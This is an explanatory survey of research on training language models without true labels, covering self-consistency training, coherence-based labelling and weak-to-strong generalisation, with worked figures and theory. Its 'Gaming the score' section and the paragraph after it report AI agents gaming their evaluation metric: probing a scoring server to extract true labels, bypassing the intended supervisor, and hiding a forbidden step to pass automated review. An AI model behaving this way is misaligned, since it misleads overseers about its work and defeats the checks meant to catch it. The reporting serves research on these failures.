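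In the simplest version of the theory, a response's rating is the probability that the original model gives to the whole response. Finding the response with the highest rating can be hard because a model writes one word at a time. Suppose it begins with "The" 60% of the time and "A" 40% of the time. After "The", two continuations are equally likely, so each of those responses has a probability of 30%. After "A", there is only one continuation, so that response has a probability of 40%. Choosing the most likely word at each step therefore produces a 30% response instead of the 40% one. Training can make the 40% response the usual one, so the model doesn't have to search for it each time.

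Huang, Block and colleagues define sharpening with two tolerances, ε and δ. A model is sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to the original model's most likely response. Sharpening takes more samples when that response has a low probability under the original model. If the original model produces it once in a million attempts, for example, it takes a million samples on average to see it once. They prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities can avoid needing these extra samples.

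The theory describes how a model can come to prefer its highest-rated responses, but it does not establish whether those responses are correct. In tests with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 sampled responses often gave better results than choosing the most likely word at each step. This suggests that probability and correctness are often correlated on such tasks.

In experiments by He and colleagues, training rarely changed whether a model's preferred answer was right. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence rather than for agreement. Its preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong in 22 cases, changed from wrong to right in two, and changed from right to wrong in one.

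Zuo and colleagues found that a model can do better than its own original vote, although sharpening might seem to rule this out. On one set of competition problems, a model's single answers after training were over 20 points more accurate than the majority vote of its original answers. This is probably because the model uses the same network for every question, so training on one question changes its answers to others, and later votes improve. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, training on any one of six problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong still led the model to solve two other problems. However, those two were the ones the model had learned to solve when it trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

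### Collapse under longer training

A model rewarded for agreement among its own answers can get the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems using majority votes among its own answers. Its accuracy on three other tests rose for the first 400 to 600 steps, about as fast as with the true answers, and then collapsed. Peak accuracy was about twice the original model's and 75% of what training on the true answers eventually achieved. As accuracy collapsed, the reward jumped, because the model had begun to write near-random text followed by almost the same final answer whatever the question.

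The researchers found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. One per cent of the data was enough, but this requires some true answers.
- They took all the labels from the original model and never updated them. Giving one answer to every question no longer earned the full reward, and the model performed about as well as it had at its peak with updated labels.
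- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without true answers by how strongly the model's answers agreed.

He and colleagues tested whether better settings would solve the problem. They compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence, and adjusted the settings for each. Nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding average confidence per word led to repetition.

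The amount of data also mattered. Training on 32 or 128 problems for 600 steps did not cause a collapse, but training on 512 or more did. With few problems, the model soon agrees with itself on all of them and has little left to learn from the reward, so it changes less overall. This may be why majority-vote training works on small tests such as AIME 2024, which has 30 questions. Those successes are therefore weak evidence that the method would work as a main source of supervision, where developers would want to train on far more data.

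A related kind of collapse can occur when developers train models directly on generated text. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that when each generation of models learns from the previous one's output, rare material disappears first and quality then declines. Rare material is vulnerable because a sample can miss it entirely. If 1% of documents cover some topic, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them, and a model trained only on a sample without any could not learn the topic. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that the decline comes from discarding the original data. When they kept the real data and added the generated data to it, the models avoided collapse.

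Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far such findings apply to their method, which rewards a model's answers instead of training it to copy them. The mathematics problems they used all came from real competitions, and only the labels came from the model, so using real questions was not enough to prevent the collapse. The remedies that worked either limited the training or kept the labels from changing with the model.

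### Agreement among several models

Developers can also take the vote among different models, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes an experiment in which several models were trained in parallel and voted on the labels for the next round. On problems beyond the range of the training data, the vote worked better when each model learned from its own generated examples than when all the models learned from the same ones. This suggests that agreement between models is more informative when the models differ.

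Majority voting helps less when models share errors. If five models are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they all give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the other half, the figure falls to 64%. If they always agree, it is 60%, the same as for one model, even though every vote is unanimous. A developer who sees only the votes can't tell whether the models agree because the answer is right or because they learned the same mistake.

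Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that models' mistakes tend to become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, voting among the best models will help less, and unanimous agreement will be weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Using models from different companies may not solve this, since they often learn from much of the same text. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, adding judges from other model families did not prevent the collapse.

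### Searching for labels that fit together

Majority voting only compares answers to the same question. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead look for consistency across thousands of questions. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, starts with unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that gives a high value to:

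U = α × M − I

M measures how well the labels predict each other. To calculate it, the researchers hide one label at a time, show the model all the other labelled examples and record the logarithm of the probability it gives to the hidden label. M is the sum of these logarithms. I is the number of contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α, usually between 20 and 50, sets the balance between M and I.

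For example, the claims to be labelled might include "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with the reverse of each. If honesty is labelled as more harmless, the model can more easily predict the same label for correct code. Labels that follow one familiar concept therefore score well. Labelling every claim as true would also make each label easy to predict from the others, but the penalty for contradictions would lower the score because each claim and its reverse would both be labelled true.

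A set of 2,560 claims has 2^2,560 possible labellings, far too many to compare, so the search begins with random labels for about eight claims. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that the model rates most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. To recover from early mistakes, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

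The table gives the accuracy of Llama models fine-tuned on labels from different sources. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and Alpaca compares the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot answers.

| Accuracy (%) | Coherence search | True labels | Crowdworkers' labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking GSM8K solutions | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 81.9 |
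| Alpaca | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | 77.0 |

The last task, telling which of two blog posts a man wrote, is the most relevant to scalable oversight because people are bad at it. Five annotators got about 60% right. The model got about 80% right without any human labels, so the annotators' accuracy did not limit its own.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on the labels and used that model for reinforcement learning. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, built for Claude 4 Opus, so they are weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

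The model learned more from the search's labels than from equally accurate labels made by adding random errors to the true ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that this is because the search produces labels closer to the model's own understanding of the task. This would make the labels good for elicitation, but it would also make their errors easy for the model to learn.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the method's success. It treats debate, repeated self-labelling and Wen and colleagues' search as ways to make a model's answers more probable when taken together. A pretrained model has learned from a vast amount of text which statements tend to go together, so its preference for coherence carries information. In this account, the search is unsupervised, but the whole process is not, because it relies on what people wrote in the pretraining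 data.

### When something other than truth is more coherent

Labels can be consistent with one another because they follow a concept other than the intended one. Wen and colleagues showed this with an imagined person who prefers poems that mention the sun. They asked the model only which of two poems was better, and the method did no better than guessing. The question never mentioned the sun, which was also irrelevant to the model's idea of a good poem.

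It is more worrying when the description is clear but another feature is more prominent to the model. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests for this case in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Instead of Wen and colleagues' search, they used a procedure that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels. Earlier work had found this procedure to be about as accurate. They also tested several kinds of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

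In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The researchers added a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Adding extra punctuation to a solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The character's opinion was probably more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense, which made the methods more likely to track it instead of correctness.

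Another test used political statements that a fact-checking website had rated. When the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced coherent labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On a third dataset, most methods detected toxic comments even when the prompt asked about sexually explicit ones, although the relabelling procedure avoided this mistake.

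The methods' confidence did not reveal the problem either. When the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer, confidence was about as high for the opinions as for the mathematics. Combining many probes or adding labelled examples from an easier task sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, since developers would use these methods when they have no true labels to compare with.

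Their test on computer security shows that outside labels can be useful even when they come from a very different task. The task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, using training data in which at least 99% of the sequences were safe. The score was the chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would give 0.5. None of the methods that learned from the unlabelled sequences scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

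## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Canavan and colleagues' probe learned from correct labels for a much easier task. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a stronger model on a weaker model's labels for the task itself, so the stronger model may learn to copy the weaker model's mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI designed the standard test of this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and most later work uses or adapts their design.

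### The three-step experiment

The less capable model stands in for a person who supervises a model that knows more than they do. For each task, the researchers took three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on half of the training data, using the true labels. This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled the other half.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
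3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the large model on true labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, which shows how well the large model can do the task under good supervision.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had been pretrained but not trained further as chatbots. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

The main measure is performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling that the student covers:

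PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor gets 70% of the test questions right and the strong ceiling is 90%, a student that gets 80% right has a PGR of 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

A student can have a high PGR and still be inaccurate. If the supervisor scores 52% and the ceiling is 60%, a student that scores 59% has a PGR of almost 0.9 but still gets 41% of the questions wrong. PGR is also unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 88% and the ceiling is 90%, one extra percentage point of student accuracy raises PGR by 0.5.

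Calculating PGR requires true labels, which nobody will have for tasks beyond human judgement. Researchers therefore have to develop methods on tasks with known answers and hope that they also work on tasks without them. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the true labels many times during development. To limit the risk of tuning the methods to the tests, they held back the full GPT-4 model and about half of the language tasks.

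### Results with plain fine-tuning

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The researchers turned each into yes-or-no questions with about equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would score 50%. PGR was above 0.2 even when the supervisor was far smaller than the student. It rose with the size of both models and was often above 0.5 for the largest students.

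In the chess experiments, models had to find the best move in a puzzle. PGR could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, it fell as the student grew. Training on labels from much weaker supervisors even made some students worse than the same model without any fine-tuning.

In the third setting, the models learned to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a person had preferred. This task is the closest to alignment practice, because developers build the reward models for RLHF this way. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even for small gaps between supervisor and student. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They could not explain why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks.

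The experiments also measured only the accuracy of the reward models and did not train anything with them. A reward model with a high PGR could still have errors that a language model would learn to exploit, as happened with several judges in self-rewarding experiments.

### Letting the student disagree

Plain fine-tuning rewards the student for reproducing the weak supervisor's mistakes. To counter this, the researchers added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. Let f be the student's probability that the answer to a question is "yes", w the weak supervisor's probability, and h the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. The auxiliary confidence loss is:

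L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h), where CE(f, y) = −y ln f − (1 − y) ln(1 − f)

CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from a label. The formula is equivalent to training the student on a single blended label, (1 − α)w + αh. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, which rounds to 0. If α is 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, which favours "no" even though the supervisor's label favoured "yes".

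The researchers started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns the task from the weak labels before its own predictions start to count. The researchers set the cut-off so that half of the answers in each batch became "yes", rather than rounding at 0.5. This should prevent the student from confidently giving every question the same answer, the kind of collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed in majority-vote training.

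The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, came close to GPT-3.5's performance.

The method was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and on some datasets it made no difference or made results worse. The rounding rule also requires an estimate of how many answers should be "yes", and it is practical only when there are few possible answers, so it would be hard to apply to chess moves or written advice. A confident student can also override a correct label as easily as an incorrect one.

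### Smaller steps and better preparation

Bootstrapping passes supervision through models of intermediate size. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels new data for a larger one still, and so on up to the strong student. The researchers tried this on chess puzzles, with two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles at each step. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, whose accuracy had stopped rising under plain fine-tuning.

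Bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. This fits the earlier results, in which PGR on these tasks didn't fall as the gap between the models grew, so smaller steps could help little. On chess, PGR was high for small gaps and low for large ones, so several small steps could recover more performance than one large step.

For reward modelling, the researchers instead fine-tuned the student before it saw any labels. It learned to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations and responses, without being told which responses people had preferred. This was meant to make the difference between good and bad responses more prominent in the model, so that weak labels would be enough to draw it out. The extra step raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model used for comparison had received the same fine-tuning.

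Most of the gap remained. Some of the responses may also have come from people or stronger models, so the text itself could have shown the student better behaviour than its supervisor would recognise. The researchers had not yet tested responses written only by weaker models.

Many other ideas failed in preliminary tests. Restricting how much fine-tuning could change the student did not help, nor did requiring it to give the same answer when a question was rephrased. Keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping once 70% to 80% were.

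### Choosing which labels to trust

Confidence may be a poor guide to which labels are correct. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead train a small neural network to predict whether the weak model's answer is right, using the model's internal activity at the end of the answer. They then train the student only on the labels with the highest predicted chance of being correct.

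The network needs examples with known answers, but these can come from another dataset. In one test, it learned from MMLU and then selected labels for five other sets of multiple-choice questions. The supervisor had 1 billion parameters and the student had 13 billion. The supervisor answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. The table shows the results of training the student on the same number of labels selected in different ways. The researchers measured recovery, which is like PGR but starts from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the supervisor's.

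| Labels used to train the student | Student's accuracy (%) | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Random weak labels | 74.7 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Most confident weak labels | 75.1 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Most trusted weak labels | 80.9 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| True labels | 81.2 | 1 | 1 |

The trusted labels were almost as useful as true ones, whereas random weak labels barely improved the student. Yet the PGR calculated from the same accuracies is 0.83 for the random weak labels, because the student was far better than its supervisor before training. A high PGR can therefore mostly reflect what a student could already do.

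Burns and colleagues found that, on many language tasks, putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well for their largest models as fine-tuning on true labels. If five examples were enough to draw out the models' knowledge, some of the high PGRs in the GPT-4 results may be due more to the ease of the tasks than to the training method.

The size of the benefit varied. On competition mathematics, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a supervisor that solved only 4.3% of the test problems. Reinforcement learning based on its unfiltered answers raised an 8-billion-parameter student from 18.9% to 26.0%. Using only its most trusted answers raised the student to 26.6%, just 0.6 percentage points more, and using true answers raised it to 27.4%.

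On chess puzzles, the filter made bootstrapping work better. A 0.6-billion-parameter model solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. A 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% after training directly on this model's trusted moves, and 48.2% when the supervision passed through a chain of intermediate models. The student solved only 40.0% after training on the same number of correct moves from the puzzle database.

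The weak labels beat the true ones mainly because of which puzzles the filter selected. It mostly selected easier puzzles, but a random sample of equally easy puzzles did not help students of this size. Some of the moves that the database counted as wrong were stronger than the recorded answers, according to a chess program. This explains little of the gain, because about 95% of the selected moves matched the database. When the researchers replaced the rest with the recorded answers, the student trained directly on the smallest model's moves still reached 43.6%. Training on true labels is therefore not always an upper limit, since a better choice of examples can beat it.

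The filter was much less reliable when the format of the task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. Developers who want to use it on a task that nobody can judge would need a similar task with known answers, and they couldn't directly check whether the filter still worked after switching tasks.

### An automated search for better methods

PGR gives every method a single score, which makes it easy for an AI system to search for better methods by trial and error. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did this in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026). The full paper is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues.

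The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred, similar to the reward-modelling task that had produced poor results in 2023. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best PGR they achieved was 0.23.

Each Claude agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data or studying the student's internal activity. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code on a forum. A remote server held the true labels and returned a PGR for any set of predictions. After five days, the best PGR was 0.97. The agents had used a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

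Agents did worse without different starting points. They soon converged on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human baseline. In earlier trials, agents also did worse when the researchers gave them a fixed sequence of steps. Agents without one tended to test an idea using little compute before committing to a full training run.

The comparison with the two researchers isn't quite even. The agents had more hours than two people could work in a week, and they could submit predictions to the server as often as they liked, so the test score guided their search. The 0.97 therefore partly measures how well their methods fit that particular test.

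### What the agents found

Many of the methods combined the weak labels with the strong model's own predictions. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely each weak label was to be wrong, based on how confident the supervisor was, whether the strong model agreed, and whether the strong model's preference stayed the same when the prompt was reworded. It then used Bayes' rule to calculate a new label.

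Suppose the supervisor prefers response A, and the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. If the method estimates that the supervisor is right 70% of the time on such examples, the chance that A is better is:

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37

The new label therefore favours B. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time, the result would be 0.69 and the label would still favour A. This method gives the student's predictions more weight where the supervisor seems unreliable, whereas the confidence loss gives them the same weight on every example. After the student trains on the new labels, the method recalculates them using the student's improved predictions, and the process runs twice.

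Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, looks for a pattern in the strong model's internal activity that gives consistent answers when the two responses swap places. It relies mainly on weak labels that agree with this pattern. It then adjusts the model so that its predictions are confident and don't depend on the order of the responses. A much simpler method, with a PGR of 0.68, trains first on the half of the labels in which the supervisor is most confident, then on all of them.

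The researchers then tested two of the best methods on new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about twice the human baseline. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's initial predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

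A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training systems, improved the score by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The announcement describes the method used as the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one based on Bayes' rule, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method's estimates depended on the model's initial preference between two responses, and on Anthropic's data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit the preferences properly, for instance because they did not let the model reason before choosing. The result is weak evidence about the other methods, but it shows that a large gain on small models may disappear on a larger one.

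### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise PGR without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, and had the strong model choose it without using the supervisor at all.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests to see whether they worked. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right.
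- Some agents trained many copies of a model with different random starting points, kept whichever scored highest and used it to train the next generation.
- Some used the server to extract the true labels. An agent could change its answer to one question, leave all the others alone and see whether the score rose. Agents did this for the five questions where their predictions were least certain.

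Zuo and colleagues used the same signal, the most common answer, to train models on mathematics. Using it here counts as cheating because the experiment was meant to test supervision by a weaker model. The signal would also be useless for a task without short answers to compare.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They detected and disqualified the entries that used them, and ran the main search on chatbot responses because that task was harder to game. Limiting the number of submissions did not help much, because the agents used them more carefully. Any undetected trick would inflate the result, which is another reason to give the tests on new tasks more weight than the 0.97.

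In August 2026, Anthropic released a follow-up in which Claude agents trained models to do better on public tests for alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic monitored 1,601 runs by the agents and excluded the 2.4% that involved cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others wrote training data that imitated the test. In the most troubling cases, an agent concealed a forbidden step, such as using the test data, so that its method would pass an automated review.

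### Transferring what a weak model learned

Several methods from 2026 extend on-policy distillation instead of using the weak model's answers as labels. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and a teacher assigns a probability to each possible next word. The student then adjusts its own probabilities to match. Because it gets feedback at every word, the student can learn quickly, but a weaker teacher can make it worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 56.7% to about 50% when it learned to match a smaller teacher that scored 51.3%.

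The teacher had become much better through reinforcement learning, and the researchers wanted to transfer only that improvement. Their method compares the teacher's probabilities before and after its reinforcement learning, and rewards the student for each word by:

reward = ln p_after − ln p_before

If reinforcement learning raised the probability of a step in an argument from 5% to 20%, the reward for that step is ln 4, or about 1.4. If the probability did not change, the reward is zero, even if the teacher assigns the step a high probability. This method reverses direct preference optimisation, because it calculates the reward from a change in probability that training has already made.

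The table shows the accuracy of the small teacher before and after reinforcement learning, and of three students before and after the transfer.

| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
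| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Two of the students improved even though they were already better than the trained teacher. The transfer also takes little compute. In another experiment, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 graphics processors for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for a 7-billion-parameter one. The transfer from the small model to the large one added only about four hours on eight processors and produced better results than training the large model directly for the same number of steps.

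The reward is reliable only while the student writes text that the teacher could plausibly have written. For other text, both versions of the teacher give the words very low probabilities, and the ratio of those probabilities means little. A higher reward did not always mean higher accuracy, so the researchers had to keep the student close to its original behaviour.

These results are less relevant to scalable oversight than the term "weak-to-strong" suggests, because the teacher learned from mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The method saves most of the compute needed to repeat that training on a large model, but training the small model still requires a correct reward.

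In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also start from checkable answers but leave the strong model unchanged. They train a small model to take turns reasoning about a problem with a frozen copy of itself, and reward it when the copy's final answer is correct. They then replace the copy with a stronger model. On 96 abstract grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, working with the smaller trained model raised the best accuracy of a model called Inkling from 78.1% to 81.6%. The same small model raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.6, from a different company, by 11.5 percentage points.

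Part of the gain for Kimi may have come from the procedure, which always included a prompt for a final answer when the reasoning reached its length limit, whereas the model working alone had to finish by itself. In a smaller test with Qwen models, the partner made almost no difference. Accuracy on logic questions rose from 81.2% to 82.8%, or two more correct answers out of 128, and the number of correct mathematics answers fell by one.

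Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, have a method that can work without correct answers. Before a language model picks its next word, it gives every candidate a score. The researchers take the scores of two models smaller than the student, subtract one set from the other and add the difference to the scores of the student's original version:

target scores = original student + α × (better small model − worse small model)

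The student then learns to match the probabilities that these scores produce. Whatever the two small models have in common cancels out, including limitations that the student doesn't share.

In one experiment, the better model was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the worse one was the same model before that training. An 8-billion-parameter student's average score across four mathematics competitions rose from 17.0% to 51.8%. The trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.8%, and ordinary distillation from it brought the student to only 46.5%. This version again depends on checkable answers.

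In another version, the two models were ordinary Qwen models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and the researchers trained neither of them. Although both were weaker than the student, it improved from 17.0% to 23.0% on mathematics and from 57.6% to 58.8% on code. No one had to judge or label an answer. But the difference between a larger and a smaller model includes everything that changes with size, wanted or not. Larger models are mostly just more accurate on mathematics and code, but on a task where they are also better at sounding right, the same method could make the student both more accurate and better at sounding right.

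## Why a student can outperform its teacher, and when it does not

A student that fits its weaker teacher's labels perfectly also copies every mistake in them, so it is no more accurate than the teacher. To outperform the teacher, a student has to learn the correct labels but not all of the wrong ones. The usual explanation for how it does this is that pretraining has already taught it most of what the task requires. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably also represents whether a piece of code does what the user asked. Correct labels match a distinction the student already makes, so it can learn them quickly. The teacher's mistakes come from the limitations of a smaller model, and the student may have no simple way to predict them.

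### How many mistakes students copy

In experiments with the GPT-4 family, Burns and colleagues measured how often students gave the same answers as their teachers. Agreement was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, which can only happen if the student repeats some of the teacher's mistakes. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10%. But larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones, even though a larger model has more capacity to fit any set of labels.

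Students also copied more mistakes as training went on. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell, well before it had gone through the training data once. It was learning to predict the teacher's mistakes in general rather than memorising individual examples, since it had not yet seen any example twice. With unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should end in perfect imitation of the teacher and no gain over it.

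The gain therefore depends partly on when training stops. On the language tasks, stopping at the point of highest accuracy raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Finding that point requires true labels, however, and choosing it by agreement with the teacher's labels gave only about a third of the improvement. The confidence loss reduced the decline in accuracy late in training, mainly because students trained with it copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes.

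Another test supports the idea that weak labels draw out knowledge the student already has. The researchers trained linear probes on true labels for several language tasks. The probes were right 72% of the time on the original models and 78% of the time on models already fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the models' activity.

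### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it still disagrees with the teacher after training. They studied tasks where the answer is a number and measured error as the average squared difference from the truth:

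student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's labels.

Suppose a courier charges £10 per kilogram, and half of all parcels weigh 1 kg and half weigh 2 kg. The correct prices are £10 and £20, but the teacher labels them £15 and £20, so its error is (5² + 0²) / 2 = 12.5. The student can only learn prices proportional to weight, and the rate that best fits the teacher's labels is £11 per kilogram, so it answers £11 and £22. The misfit between the student's answers and the teacher's labels is (4² + 2²) / 2 = 10. The student's error is (1² + 2²) / 2 = 2.5, which is the teacher's error minus the misfit.

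The student improved because no proportional price could match the teacher's mistake. If the teacher had labelled the parcels £12 and £24, the student could have matched those labels exactly. The misfit would have been zero, and the student would have been no better than its teacher.

The proof treats every possible set of answers as a point, so everything the student could learn forms a region. Training moves the student to the point in this region closest to the teacher. If the region contains the truth and is convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which rearranges into the inequality.

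The result therefore assumes squared error, a convex region that contains the truth, and a student that finds the best possible fit to the teacher over all inputs. Convexity is the most doubtful assumption in practice. It holds if developers train only a model's final linear layer. It generally fails if they fine-tune the whole model, as in most of the GPT-4 experiments, because the average of two networks' answers may be something that no single network of that kind can produce.

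The student may also be unable to represent the correct answer. If the courier added a fixed fee, a student limited to proportional prices would disagree with a perfectly accurate teacher and be less accurate as a result. Charikar and colleagues observed this in simulations where the better model taught the worse one. The misfit, or disagreement between student and teacher, then matched the student's loss of accuracy. So a large disagreement is a good sign only if there is other reason to think that the student represents the task better than its teacher.

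A second theorem allows the student to see a limited number of examples and the truth to lie slightly outside the student's region, but this adds error terms. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. It also weakens the convexity assumption by studying weighted averages of several strong models, with an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

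Charikar and colleagues tested the inequality by training models to predict properties of molecules, such as how well they dissolve. The student was a pretrained 12-layer network, the teachers had two layers, and the researchers trained only a final linear layer for each task. The student's improvement over its teacher was close to the misfit. But the simple inequality did not quite hold on one of the three datasets, where the students' errors of 1.07 to 1.24 were 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit. The formula still picked out the best of eight students. This use requires an estimate of each teacher's true error, which nobody could make for a task beyond human judgement.

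### When correct neighbours outweigh wrong ones

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a different explanation, based on which examples the student treats as similar. The teacher in the paper's example was a crude rule for labelling film reviews. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appeared more often. Otherwise it gave no label.

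The teacher would mislabel a positive review that describes a horrible villain. But it would correctly label many paraphrases of that review, such as one that calls the villain frightening and the acting incredible. A student that gives similar reviews the same label can't copy the mistake without contradicting the teacher on these paraphrases. If there are enough of them, the student fits the teacher's labels best by labelling the original review correctly.

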